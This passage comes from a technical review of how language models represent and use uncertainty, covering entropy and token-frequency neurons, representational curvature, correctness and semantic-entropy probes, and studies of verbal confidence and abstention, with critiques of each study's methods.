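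The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell by about 12%, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Baroni and colleagues think overconfidence increased too much for the loss of entropy neurons to be the only cause. Other parts of the network may also have depended on normalised inputs.

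*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found entropy neurons in newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, however, these neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights don't reliably identify them.

The researchers then ablated the entropy neurons on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were ablated. Only 0.4% of answers from the model's own knowledge switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but the effect is small. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, 7–9% of random sets of neurons changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons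 did. The entropy neurons must still do more than rescale logits, because the models always chose the most likely token and rescaling alone could not have changed which token that was.

Entropy neurons may not explain why chat training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. But it compared only the neurons' weights, and unchanged neurons can still behave differently if earlier layers activate them more or less. Its method for selecting neurons, which looked for large weights, also could have missed some in the Llama 3 family.

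Models also seem to adjust confidence before the final normalisation. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the final normalisation and $W_U$ to the residual stream after every layer, a technique called the logit lens. On multiple-choice questions in the humanities, Phi-2's accuracy levelled off at layer 26. Its calibration error rose until layer 28, then fell until layer 31 with little change in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues also found that shifting activations along a direction in the residual stream improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

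The logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, where the model's vector is not yet in a form suited to $W_U$. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which used the same measure, found that the top token in middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. This is less of a concern for Phi-2, where the correction happens late.

### Token-frequency neurons

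Stolfo and colleagues also identified neurons that change confidence by making common words more or less likely. These token-frequency neurons shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, $p_{\text{freq}}$. For a shift of size $c$,

$$\ell_i' = \ell_i + c\ln p_{\text{freq},i}, \qquad p_i' \propto p_i\; p_{\text{freq},i}^{\,c}$$

Suppose a model gives "lake" a probability of 0.90, "fjord" 0.06 and "the" 0.04, while their relative frequencies are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. With $c=0.5$, the probabilities become about 0.85, 0.03 and 0.13. The entropy rises from 0.57 to 0.73 bits, and "the" overtakes "fjord". Unlike pure rescaling, this shift can change how the tokens rank.

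In Pythia-410M, less certain predictions tended to be closer to the overall token frequency distribution. To find neurons that control this distance, the researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer, then repeated the ablation while holding fixed the logits' component along the frequency direction. For some neurons, a large part of the ablation's effect disappeared. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, where about 60% of the strongest neurons' effect passed through this direction.

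One neuron in Pythia-410M moved predictions towards the frequency distribution by suppressing common words. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to overpredict these words, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to their true frequencies. The neuron made predictions less certain in general text but more certain in repeated passages, where ablating it increased entropy. The effect of a frequency shift depends on what the model already expects, so boosting common words raises entropy if the model expects a rare word such as "fjord" but lowers it if the model expects "the".

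Later work found related effects elsewhere in models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that a few extreme coordinates of the last layer's activations favour frequent tokens in models including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises research that found coordinated neurons involved in handling rare tokens scattered through the network. The PC1 of value vectors might follow word frequency in large models. If so, it could affect entropy by making common words more likely, without representing uncertainty.

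### The curvature of a text's representations

Confidence may also depend on how representations change from one token to the next. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, treated the residual-stream vectors at successive positions in one layer as points on a path. If the path is straight, the next point should be easier to extrapolate. They measured each bend as the angle between successive steps:

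$$\Delta_k = x_{k+1}-x_k, \qquad c_k = \arccos\frac{\Delta_{k+1}\cdot\Delta_k}{\|\Delta_{k+1}\|\,\|\Delta_k\|}$$

Two steps in the same direction give an angle of 0°, and a right-angled turn gives 90°. The curvature at a token is the average of the three most recent angles.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, paths were straightest in the middle layers, where curvature also predicted next-token entropy best. The correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia-2.8B, the relationship appeared after about 0.7% of training, as the paths began to straighten.

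King and colleagues then moved the current token's vector in a middle layer 300 times per token, each time by a fifth of the length of a step, and correlated the changes in curvature and entropy. When they moved it within the plane of the last two steps, higher curvature tended to go with higher entropy. The relationship was weaker when they moved it along the main directions of the text's earlier steps. They found no reliable relationship when they moved it in random directions or along the directions in which activations vary most in general.

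The lack of correlation between curvature and entropy for random directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because geometry alone predicts it. The last two steps of the path lie in a plane, and in a space of 1,600 dimensions, almost all of a random move lies outside that plane. Moving the endpoint the same distance to either side of the plane bends the path equally, but for small moves, entropy should change in opposite directions. The changes in curvature and entropy would therefore be uncorrelated even if the moves strongly affected entropy. The positive result for moves within the plane is more informative, but those moves also change the vector's content, so curvature itself may not be the cause.

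The researchers also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty or a reward for curvature in layers 7 and 8 of 12. Compared with ordinary training, straighter paths slightly reduced entropy on all three test sets, and more curved paths increased it on two. The models had similar loss on held-out text. The researchers measured these effects only on sentences where both kinds of training had changed curvature as intended, so the effect on all text could be smaller.

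### What this means for value vectors

Entropy neurons in the last layer can change confidence after the model has computed every value vector for the current prediction. An ordering of the value vectors by entropy could therefore be an input to these neurons, or a by-product of computations that affect the output in another way. The curvature results suggest that the relation between vectors at successive positions may also influence confidence, and PC1 of the final token's value vectors may not capture that relation.

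Experiments on repeated text show that attention can influence entropy neurons. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Stolfo and colleagues forced the main induction head in GPT-2 Small to attend only to the first token of the text, which reduced the strongest entropy neuron's activation from about 9 to 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to the specific token the head copies.

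In this case, the head draws mainly on the value vectors of earlier tokens, whereas Agarwal and colleagues measured those of the final token. The signal is also indirect. The induction heads were not the main direct input to five of the six entropy neurons, and strong direct contributions came from later components, including feed-forward steps in layers 8–10 and an attention head in the last layer.

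The last-layer head shows that such a connection is possible in GPT-2, where each layer's feed-forward step uses the output of its attention step. In Pythia models, the two steps run in parallel on the same input, so last-layer value vectors cannot affect the last layer's entropy neurons. When Agarwal and colleagues cut the axis in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the cut did not change these neurons' activations. It could affect the output only by changing the logits directly or changing the length of the final vector.

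Researchers could look for a connection in the weights before running any intervention. If $u_h$ is head $h$'s part of the entropy axis, $W_O u_h$ is the direction that the axis adds to the residual stream. If most of $W_O u_h$ lies in the directions that $W_U$ ignores, moving along the axis could rescale the logits just as entropy neurons do. If it lies along the frequency direction, the axis would favour or suppress common words. In models where attention comes first, the final token's direct contribution to an entropy neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ is, apart from normalisation,

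$$\alpha_{TT}\; w_{\text{in}}\cdot W_O v_T$$

If this contribution changed with the token's position on the entropy axis, the axis would at least help to determine the neuron's activation.

Researchers could then measure how much this route matters by swapping axis coordinates between prompts. Suppose giving a confident prompt the coordinate of an uncertain one raises its output entropy by 1 bit. They would then repeat the swap while holding the entropy neurons and the final LayerNorm denominator at their original values. If entropy rose by only 0.2 bits, most of the effect would depend on these neurons or on rescaling. If it still rose by 1 bit, the axis would be changing the logits by another route.

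## What can an internal reading add to the output probabilities?

Anyone who can read a model's activations can usually also read its output probabilities and compute next-token entropy from them exactly. An internal estimate of that entropy is at best a less accurate copy. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, PC1 of the value vectors accounts for only about 35% of the variation in entropy ranks on mixed prompts. Reading the last layer's value vectors also saves little time, because the model has done most of the computation for the prediction by then.

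An internal reading is useful only if it provides information that next-token entropy does not. It might show whether an answer is correct, or how uncertain the model is about a whole answer rather than its next token. It might also show, before the model has written anything, how likely the model is to succeed.

### Correctness in 11 models

Researchers usually evaluate such readings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

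Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained correctness probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They gave each model a question with a supplied answer, either right or wrong, and fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at the last token. On held-out questions, the AUC ranged from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B. A probe given only the answer's length reached 0.54.

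Cho and colleagues used partial least squares to count the dimensions the signal occupies. This method resembles PCA but picks directions by how strongly they vary with the correctness label. Accuracy peaked at 2 to 8 directions, depending on the model, and then fell. In GPT-2, the AUC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32. Cho and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the signal occupies few dimensions. The small dataset could also explain part of the fall, because with only about a thousand training examples, each extra direction fits more noise.

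Within these few dimensions, a simple rule works as well as a trained probe. If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average activations for correct and wrong answers, the confidence that an answer with activation $x$ is correct is

$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}+e^{-\|x-\mu_w\|}}$$

An activation at a distance of 2 from the average for correct answers and 3 from the average for wrong answers gets a confidence of 0.73. Across nine models, scoring confidence from these two distances came within about 0.02 AUC of a linear probe, so the activations for correct and wrong answers differ mainly in their averages.

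### Steering, erasure and the five-dimension bound

Cho and colleagues tested the signal with three interventions, of which only steering changed what a model wrote. They steered Qwen2-7B by adding the correctness direction to its residual stream while it answered 617 other TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% when they steered most strongly towards wrong answers and 52% when they steered most strongly towards correct ones. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 percentage points.

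The effect in five other models ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. It was weakest in Gemma-2-2B, where a control direction at right angles to the learned one changed the error rate by 4.5 points the opposite way. The evidence is therefore good for Qwen2-7B but weak for Gemma. The researchers scored answers by counting words shared with reference answers, so a change in wording could be mistaken for a change in accuracy.

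In the erasure test, they removed the correctness direction from stored activations, and detection fell to chance in all five models tested. This was expected, because once correct and wrong answers have the same average activation, a linear probe can't tell them apart, however many directions carry the information. But when they removed one probe direction after another, as Jiang did, the AUC was still 0.72–0.75 in the three larger models after 32 rounds.

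The claim that the signal has at most five causal dimensions comes from distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions where swapping the values between a correct and a wrong example flips a prediction. Here, a classifier trained on stored activations made the prediction, and the language model never ran with the swapped values. The bound therefore describes how many dimensions the classifier needs, not how many the language model uses. It is also loose, since a single dimension came within 0.011 AUC of the best result in every model.

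### Misconceptions and standard questions

Cho and colleagues compared the probes with several measures based on outputs, including P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, probes in four models scored 0.80–0.94, while P(True), token entropy and a measure based on several sampled answers scored 0.44–0.64.

A second experiment on Qwen2-7B shows that this advantage depends on the questions. The table compares the AUCs of P(True) and the distance rule on SciQ (science questions), FEVER (claims to verify) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

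| Dataset | P(True) | Distance to the averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Output measures fail on TruthfulQA because its questions elicit confident errors, which a model also says are true when asked. The comparison also favours the internal reading because, unlike P(True), it was trained on labelled examples from other TruthfulQA questions and could learn what popular myths have in common.

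### Correct, or only judged correct?

A correctness probe may detect the model's assessment of an answer, which usually agrees with the truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by collecting cases where they conflict. If a model outputs 197 for 14 × 14 and then rates that answer correct, a probe for truth should score the answer low, while a probe for the model's assessment should score it high.

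Lu had four models answer mathematics and film questions several times, then asked each model whether its answers were correct and kept only confident judgements. The probe direction was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, recorded before the model judged the answers. Lu fitted the probe on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, its scores tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model endorsed than for right answers that the model rejected (AUC 0.57–0.87).

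The probe can still be useful on ordinary answers despite this result. Suppose the probe and the model's judgement both depend on a single estimate the model forms of how plausible an answer is. Choosing cases where the judgement is wrong then selects cases where the estimate is wrong, so the probe has to fail on them too. However, the result suggests that the probe has little information that the judgement lacks, which would explain why probes and P(True) perform about equally well on standard questions.

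Lu also estimated a correctness direction by comparing right and wrong answers that received the same judgement. On the conflicting cases, this direction ranked right answers above wrong ones less often than chance in all eight tests (AUC 0.17–0.44). A single shared estimate could also produce this result, because right answers would tend to have higher estimates than wrong ones even among endorsed answers.

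### Uncertainty over whole answers

Next-token entropy counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different continuations, although they give the same answer. Semantic entropy corrects for this in three steps, which Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe as follows. The model answers a question several times, typically ten. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Finally, the share of answers in each group $C_k$ serves as its probability:

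$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p(C_k)\log_2 p(C_k)$$

Suppose the ten answers are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "Lyon" twice and "Marseille" once. Treated as four different strings, they have an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 1.16 bits.

Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples cannot exceed $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so a model that is split evenly between 20 answers (4.32 bits) will seem more certain than it is. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that these estimates are too low at typical sample sizes. The estimate also depends on which model groups the answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, uses a different grouping model from some earlier implementations, so scores from different studies are not strictly comparable.

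Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, which an internal reading could save. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations for one answer to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low. Training the probes requires samples from the model but no reference answers. The probes reached an AUC of 0.70–0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had generated any of its answer.

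To test whether the probes relied on a spurious correlation, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without such passages. A passage on an unrelated topic would have been a useful control, since the probe might respond to any added text.

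Kossen and colleagues then used the probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar datasets, the probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new datasets, their AUC was 0.02–0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. Sampling the answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

Later evaluations are less consistent about whether internal readings outperform methods based on sampled answers. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.88 for a correctness probe on trivia questions and 0.83 for a sampling method, but the figures come from different papers with different set-ups, and the probe had trained on the same dataset. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the spread of activations in a single pass distinguished known from invented entities with an AUC of 0.94–0.98, compared with 0.71–0.83 for semantic entropy.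 Semantic entropy was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, which is a different task because a model can recognise a name and still get the facts about it wrong.

Semantic entropy, like token entropy, can be low when a model is consistently wrong. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, and that it distinguished them with an AUC of only 0.58. Probes they trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate correct from wrong answers. This is compatible with the better results of Kossen and colleagues, whose datasets did not specifically target misconceptions. Even a probe that predicts entropy perfectly will miss low-entropy errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore combines an entropy score with the score of a correctness probe.

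### Before the first word

At the end of a question, the model outputs only the probabilities for the first token of its answer. If it is likely to begin with "Let's" or "First", the entropy of those probabilities is a poor guide to whether it will solve the problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model would succeed.

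On mathematics problems, a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words of the question, so the activations added a lot. On programming problems, they sometimes added nothing. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe reached 0.81, while the predictor that used only the words reached 0.83.

The probes got worse when models reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to extract. The longer a model reasons, the more its success may also depend on steps it has not yet taken.

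Even an imperfect early reading can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to a suitable model from a pool. On one set of mathematics problems, this was as accurate as using the best single model and cost up to 70% less.

### New datasets

Correctness probes often fail on questions from datasets they weren't trained on. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, the average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers, the AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47 for six models.

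New probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98, so the information was present there, but its direction was almost at right angles to the one for TruthfulQA. The old probe's AUC of 0.18 means that it mostly ranked wrong answers above right ones. Reversing its sign would give 0.82, but knowing to do that requires labelled answers from the new dataset. Training on several datasets raised the average on an unseen one to 0.73–0.91 in the instruction-tuned models.

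In the most extensive test, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes. Their baseline was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.68. This baseline requires no extra runs of the model, because the model computes the token probabilities as it writes.

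The table shows how well each score picks out unreliable answers to reject, using Llama-3.1-8B with a probe on a middle layer. A result of 1 means the best possible order, and 0 means a random one. The answer's probability needs no training, so its result is always 0.57 for short answers and −0.01 for long ones.

| What the probe trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
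| A range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probe beat the answer's probability only on the dataset it had trained on. For long answers, the probability was useless, so a probe trained on the right dataset was an improvement. Grading the answers with another language model made transfer look better, but the probe still did worse on datasets it had not trained on. Stacey and colleagues also found that middle layers transferred better than the last layer, and that averaging over the answer's tokens worked better than using a single token. The value-vector measurements use the last layer and a single token.

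Better training labels can help a probe transfer to other datasets. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and trained the probe to predict whether that label was right. Correct and wrong answers got each label equally often, so the probe could not succeed by recognising features of the answer, such as its length. After training on trivia questions, nonlinear probes scored 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons, though the two types of probe also used activations from different tokens.

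In Gemma-2-2B, Bhandari and colleagues kept only the directions along which activations varied most and retrained the probe. With 16 directions, the probe kept 72% of its above-chance performance on trivia but had no significant success on PopQA. With 256, it lost nothing on PopQA. These results are compatible with the count of 2 to 8 dimensions because that method chose its directions using correctness labels, and a signal along a single direction can be spread thinly over hundreds of high-variance ones. For the same reason, PC1, the direction of highest variance, may miss much of the signal.

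### A model's own text

Most of Cho and colleagues' correctness results come from ready-made answers, not answers the models wrote. They compared the two kinds on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, where they could score Qwen2-7B's answers exactly. The AUC was 0.96 on ready-made answers and 0.69 on the model's own. The model's own errors are probably harder to detect because they are the wrong options it rated most likely.

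Entropy is also lower when a model reads its own text. G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. If there were only two options, an entropy of 0.02 nats would mean that one had a probability of about 0.997. A warning threshold of 1 nat would flag most of the web text and almost none of the model's own answers.

This gap can make a poor entropy reading look accurate. If half of a test set is the model's own text and half is web text, a signal that only distinguishes the two could have a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with entropy, but it would not help find the uncertain parts of an answer.

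The directions that encode entropy also differ between web text and the model's own text, as their nearly perpendicular curves showed. To rule out an effect of the chat format, G. and Lindsey had the same model read conversations in which either it or a smaller Qwen model had written the assistant's replies. The curves for the two sets of replies were still nearly perpendicular. A direction fitted on text the model didn't write may therefore be a poor measure of entropy when the model is writing, which is when users most need to know its confidence.

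The problem may be smaller in small models. In the same study, models of about two billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers. But G. and Lindsey compared the directions only in the 70-billion-parameter model.

### A procedure for checking an internal reading

These failures suggest six checks for any internal measure of uncertainty:

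1. Name the target. Next-token entropy, semantic entropy, the model's opinion of its answer and actual correctness can all disagree.
2. Compare the reading with next-token entropy, the answer's probability and P(True). For a reading taken before the answer, include a predictor that uses only the words of the question.
3. Split the data by question, so that different answers to one question never appear in both training and test sets.
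4. Test on answers the model wrote itself.
5. Test on a new domain without refitting the direction or changing its sign.
6. Intervene, to find out whether the model uses the signal. A reading can be a good warning light without passing this check, but it cannot support a claim about how the model works.

The second check needs more than a correlation. If PC1 correlates at 0.59 with entropy, and entropy correlates at 0.40 with errors, PC1 will correlate with errors at about 0.24 even if it contains nothing else of use. A fairer test fits two predictors of whether an answer is wrong, one from the output measures $H$ alone and one from $H$ and the internal reading $z$. The reading adds something if the second has a lower average loss on new questions:

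$$\text{gain} = L(H) - L(H, z) > 0$$

Here $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened.

Agarwal and colleagues have done only part of this for PC1 of the value vectors:

| Check | Status for PC1 |
|---|---|
| Target | Named: mainly next-token entropy, which the output already gives |
| Comparison with outputs | Missing: output entropy is the target, not a competitor |
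| Separate data | Partial: separate prompts in the intervention experiments, but not for the correlations on mixed prompts |
| The model's own answers | Missing: the prompts are existing text or lists of labelled words |
| New domain | Missing: they fitted a new PC1 for each set of prompts |
| Intervention | Done in Pythia-410M, with no clear effect on calibration |

The paper does describe the geometry as "used during inference rather than merely encoded during training". Its evidence is that value vectors move along PC1 as a prompt gains examples. This observation does not replace the last check.

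The missing checks would take little compute on Llama-3.2-1B, which has the strongest correlation on mixed prompts. Researchers could fix PC1 and its sign using those prompts, have the model answer trivia and mathematics questions, and record the PC1 coordinate at the end of each answer. They could then test whether adding this coordinate improves error predictions based on the answer's probability and token entropies. The mathematics questions would also help show whether the change of sign on mathematics prompts is real.

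## Do stated confidence and decisions to abstain draw on internal confidence signals?

Removing or shifting the entropy axis in Pythia-410M had no clear effect on calibration. In other experiments, changing a model's activations has altered the confidence it states and whether it answers. Those results are stronger evidence that models use internal confidence signals. They also suggest that "confidence" can refer to several internal quantities, which appear at different tokens and predict different things.

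### Where a confidence rating comes from

Verbal confidence is the rating a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. The model could compute this rating at that point, or it could evaluate its answer earlier and retrieve the result.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request for one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, immediately before the model's rating. The model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. Any confidence signal there must come from an earlier evaluation.

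The best evidence for such a signal comes from swapping vectors between questions. The researchers copied the residual-stream vector at the line break from one question into the model's run on another, matching the questions and answers for length. A vector from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence rating for a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating for a low-confidence answer. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between answers of similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26, and the same swap one token later had no such effect. The vector at the line break therefore carried information about confidence, or about something closely tied to it, such as the difficulty of the question.

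In another test, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which reduced confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original vector at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, but restoring the vector at the next token recovered none. Steering changed the rating most in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the final colon.

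To trace the route between these positions, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention in windows of 12 layers, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Blocked attention | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| From the colon to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the colon to the question and answer | About 10%, same as the control | – |

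This pattern suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, but the line break isn't the only route. With the longer prompt, blocking all later attention to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could attend to the answer, 40% still changed.

The experiments show that Gemma evaluated the answer before the request for a rating, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question. The prompt began by referring to "an answer you previously provided", which may have encouraged an evaluation. The researchers argue that rereading an answer produces the same activations as generating it. That is true only if all the preceding text is the same, and here it differed, because the prompt began with the confidence instructions when Gemma first generated the answers.

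The rating also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and minimum log-probability, together explained 10% of the variance in ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Some of this gain could come from the question's topic or anything else that affects ratings. The summaries also cover only the tokens the model chose, so the comparison does not show how much variance predictive entropy, which also depends on the alternatives, would explain.

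The researchers found similar results at the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in part, in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, swaps changed the rating, but replacing the vector at the line break with an average had no more effect than the control. The text of the model's reasoning also contained information about confidence, which the model could probably use instead. A similar second source of information could explain the null result in Pythia-410M.

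### Choosing whether to answer

If a model uses a confidence signal, the signal should affect its decisions as well as its ratings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The study had four phases:

1. The models chose between four answers. The probability of the chosen answer, calibrated on other questions, served as the measure of confidence.
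2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers repeated the second task with Gemma on 500 of the questions while steering its activations.
4. The researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions in phase 2. Its confidence from phase 1 predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question did, although it left most of the variation unexplained. In phase 4, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but did not apply the threshold literally. If $C$ is its confidence in per cent, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was approximately

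$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The slope varied from 0.66 in Gemma to 1.80 in GPT-4o, so the relative influence of confidence and the instruction differed greatly between models.

In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a direction to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its choice. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. Averaged over layers 30–40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

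It is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers built it from the difference between questions with high and low values of the margin

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $C_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction could partly encode a preference for the fifth option instead of confidence in the answers.

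The researchers used a mediation analysis to separate two explanations for the effect of steering. Steering might shift probability from abstaining to the answers, or it might change the policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67% of the total effect to redistributed confidence and 26% to policy, with a remaining direct effect of 39%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the analysis uses a nonlinear model.

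The figure of 67% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of redistributed confidence is the change in the margin, $\Delta m$. Gemma always chose the most likely option, so it abstained whenever

$$m_{\text{baseline}} + \Delta m < 0$$

If the margin is 0.10 before steering, any intervention that lowers it by more than 0.10 makes the model abstain. Even a direction that only raised the score of the fifth option, abstention, would appear to work through redistributed confidence. The steering result is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but the mediation result can't show that it does so by changing confidence in the answers. A better measure would use only the relative probabilities of the four answers.

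Verbal confidence also predicted abstention, even after controlling for the probability of the chosen answer. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3–0.4, which suggests that they draw on partly different information.

### Confidence or commitment?

A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), compared how well a model's confidence rating predicts correctness with how well it predicts whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran tested four models without step-by-step reasoning and four with it, with Qwen 3 235B in both groups. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. A separate prompt then asked it either to commit to the answer, which a user would supposedly see, or to abstain.

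The rating predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an AUC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. For the calibrated probability of the answer, the average difference was only 0.015 in the models without reasoning.

We would expect the rating to predict abstention somewhat better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its rating is below 70%, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, but it can't predict correctness perfectly if some answers rated 80% are wrong.

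Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that the answer's probability could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither outcome, and concludes that the rating contains a separate signal of readiness to commit.

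That argument fails if the same noise affects the decision. Suppose the rating is $R = E + \varepsilon$, where $E$ is the evidence that the answer is correct and $\varepsilon$ is an error. The model abstains when $R$ is below a threshold. Removing $E$ leaves $\varepsilon$, which is unrelated to correctness but still predicts abstention, because a negative error makes $R$ more likely to fall below the threshold. The results show that ratings and decisions share a component that does not track correctness. It could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

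Activations in Gemma 4 31B also predicted whether the model would abstain better than they predicted correctness. At the token just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, linear probes reached an AUC of 0.94 for the later decision and 0.66 for correctness. At the last token of the question, the AUC for the decision was only 0.68. Kumaran infers that the signal mostly appears after the model has committed to an answer. But the last token of the question came before the list of options, so part of the increase in AUC could come from reading the options.

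Kumaran then tried to separate verbal confidence from the answer's probability. Let $r$ be the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings, and let $p$ be the same difference for high and low answer probabilities. The part of $r$ at right angles to $p$ is

$$r_\perp = r - \frac{r\cdot p}{\|p\|^2}\,p$$

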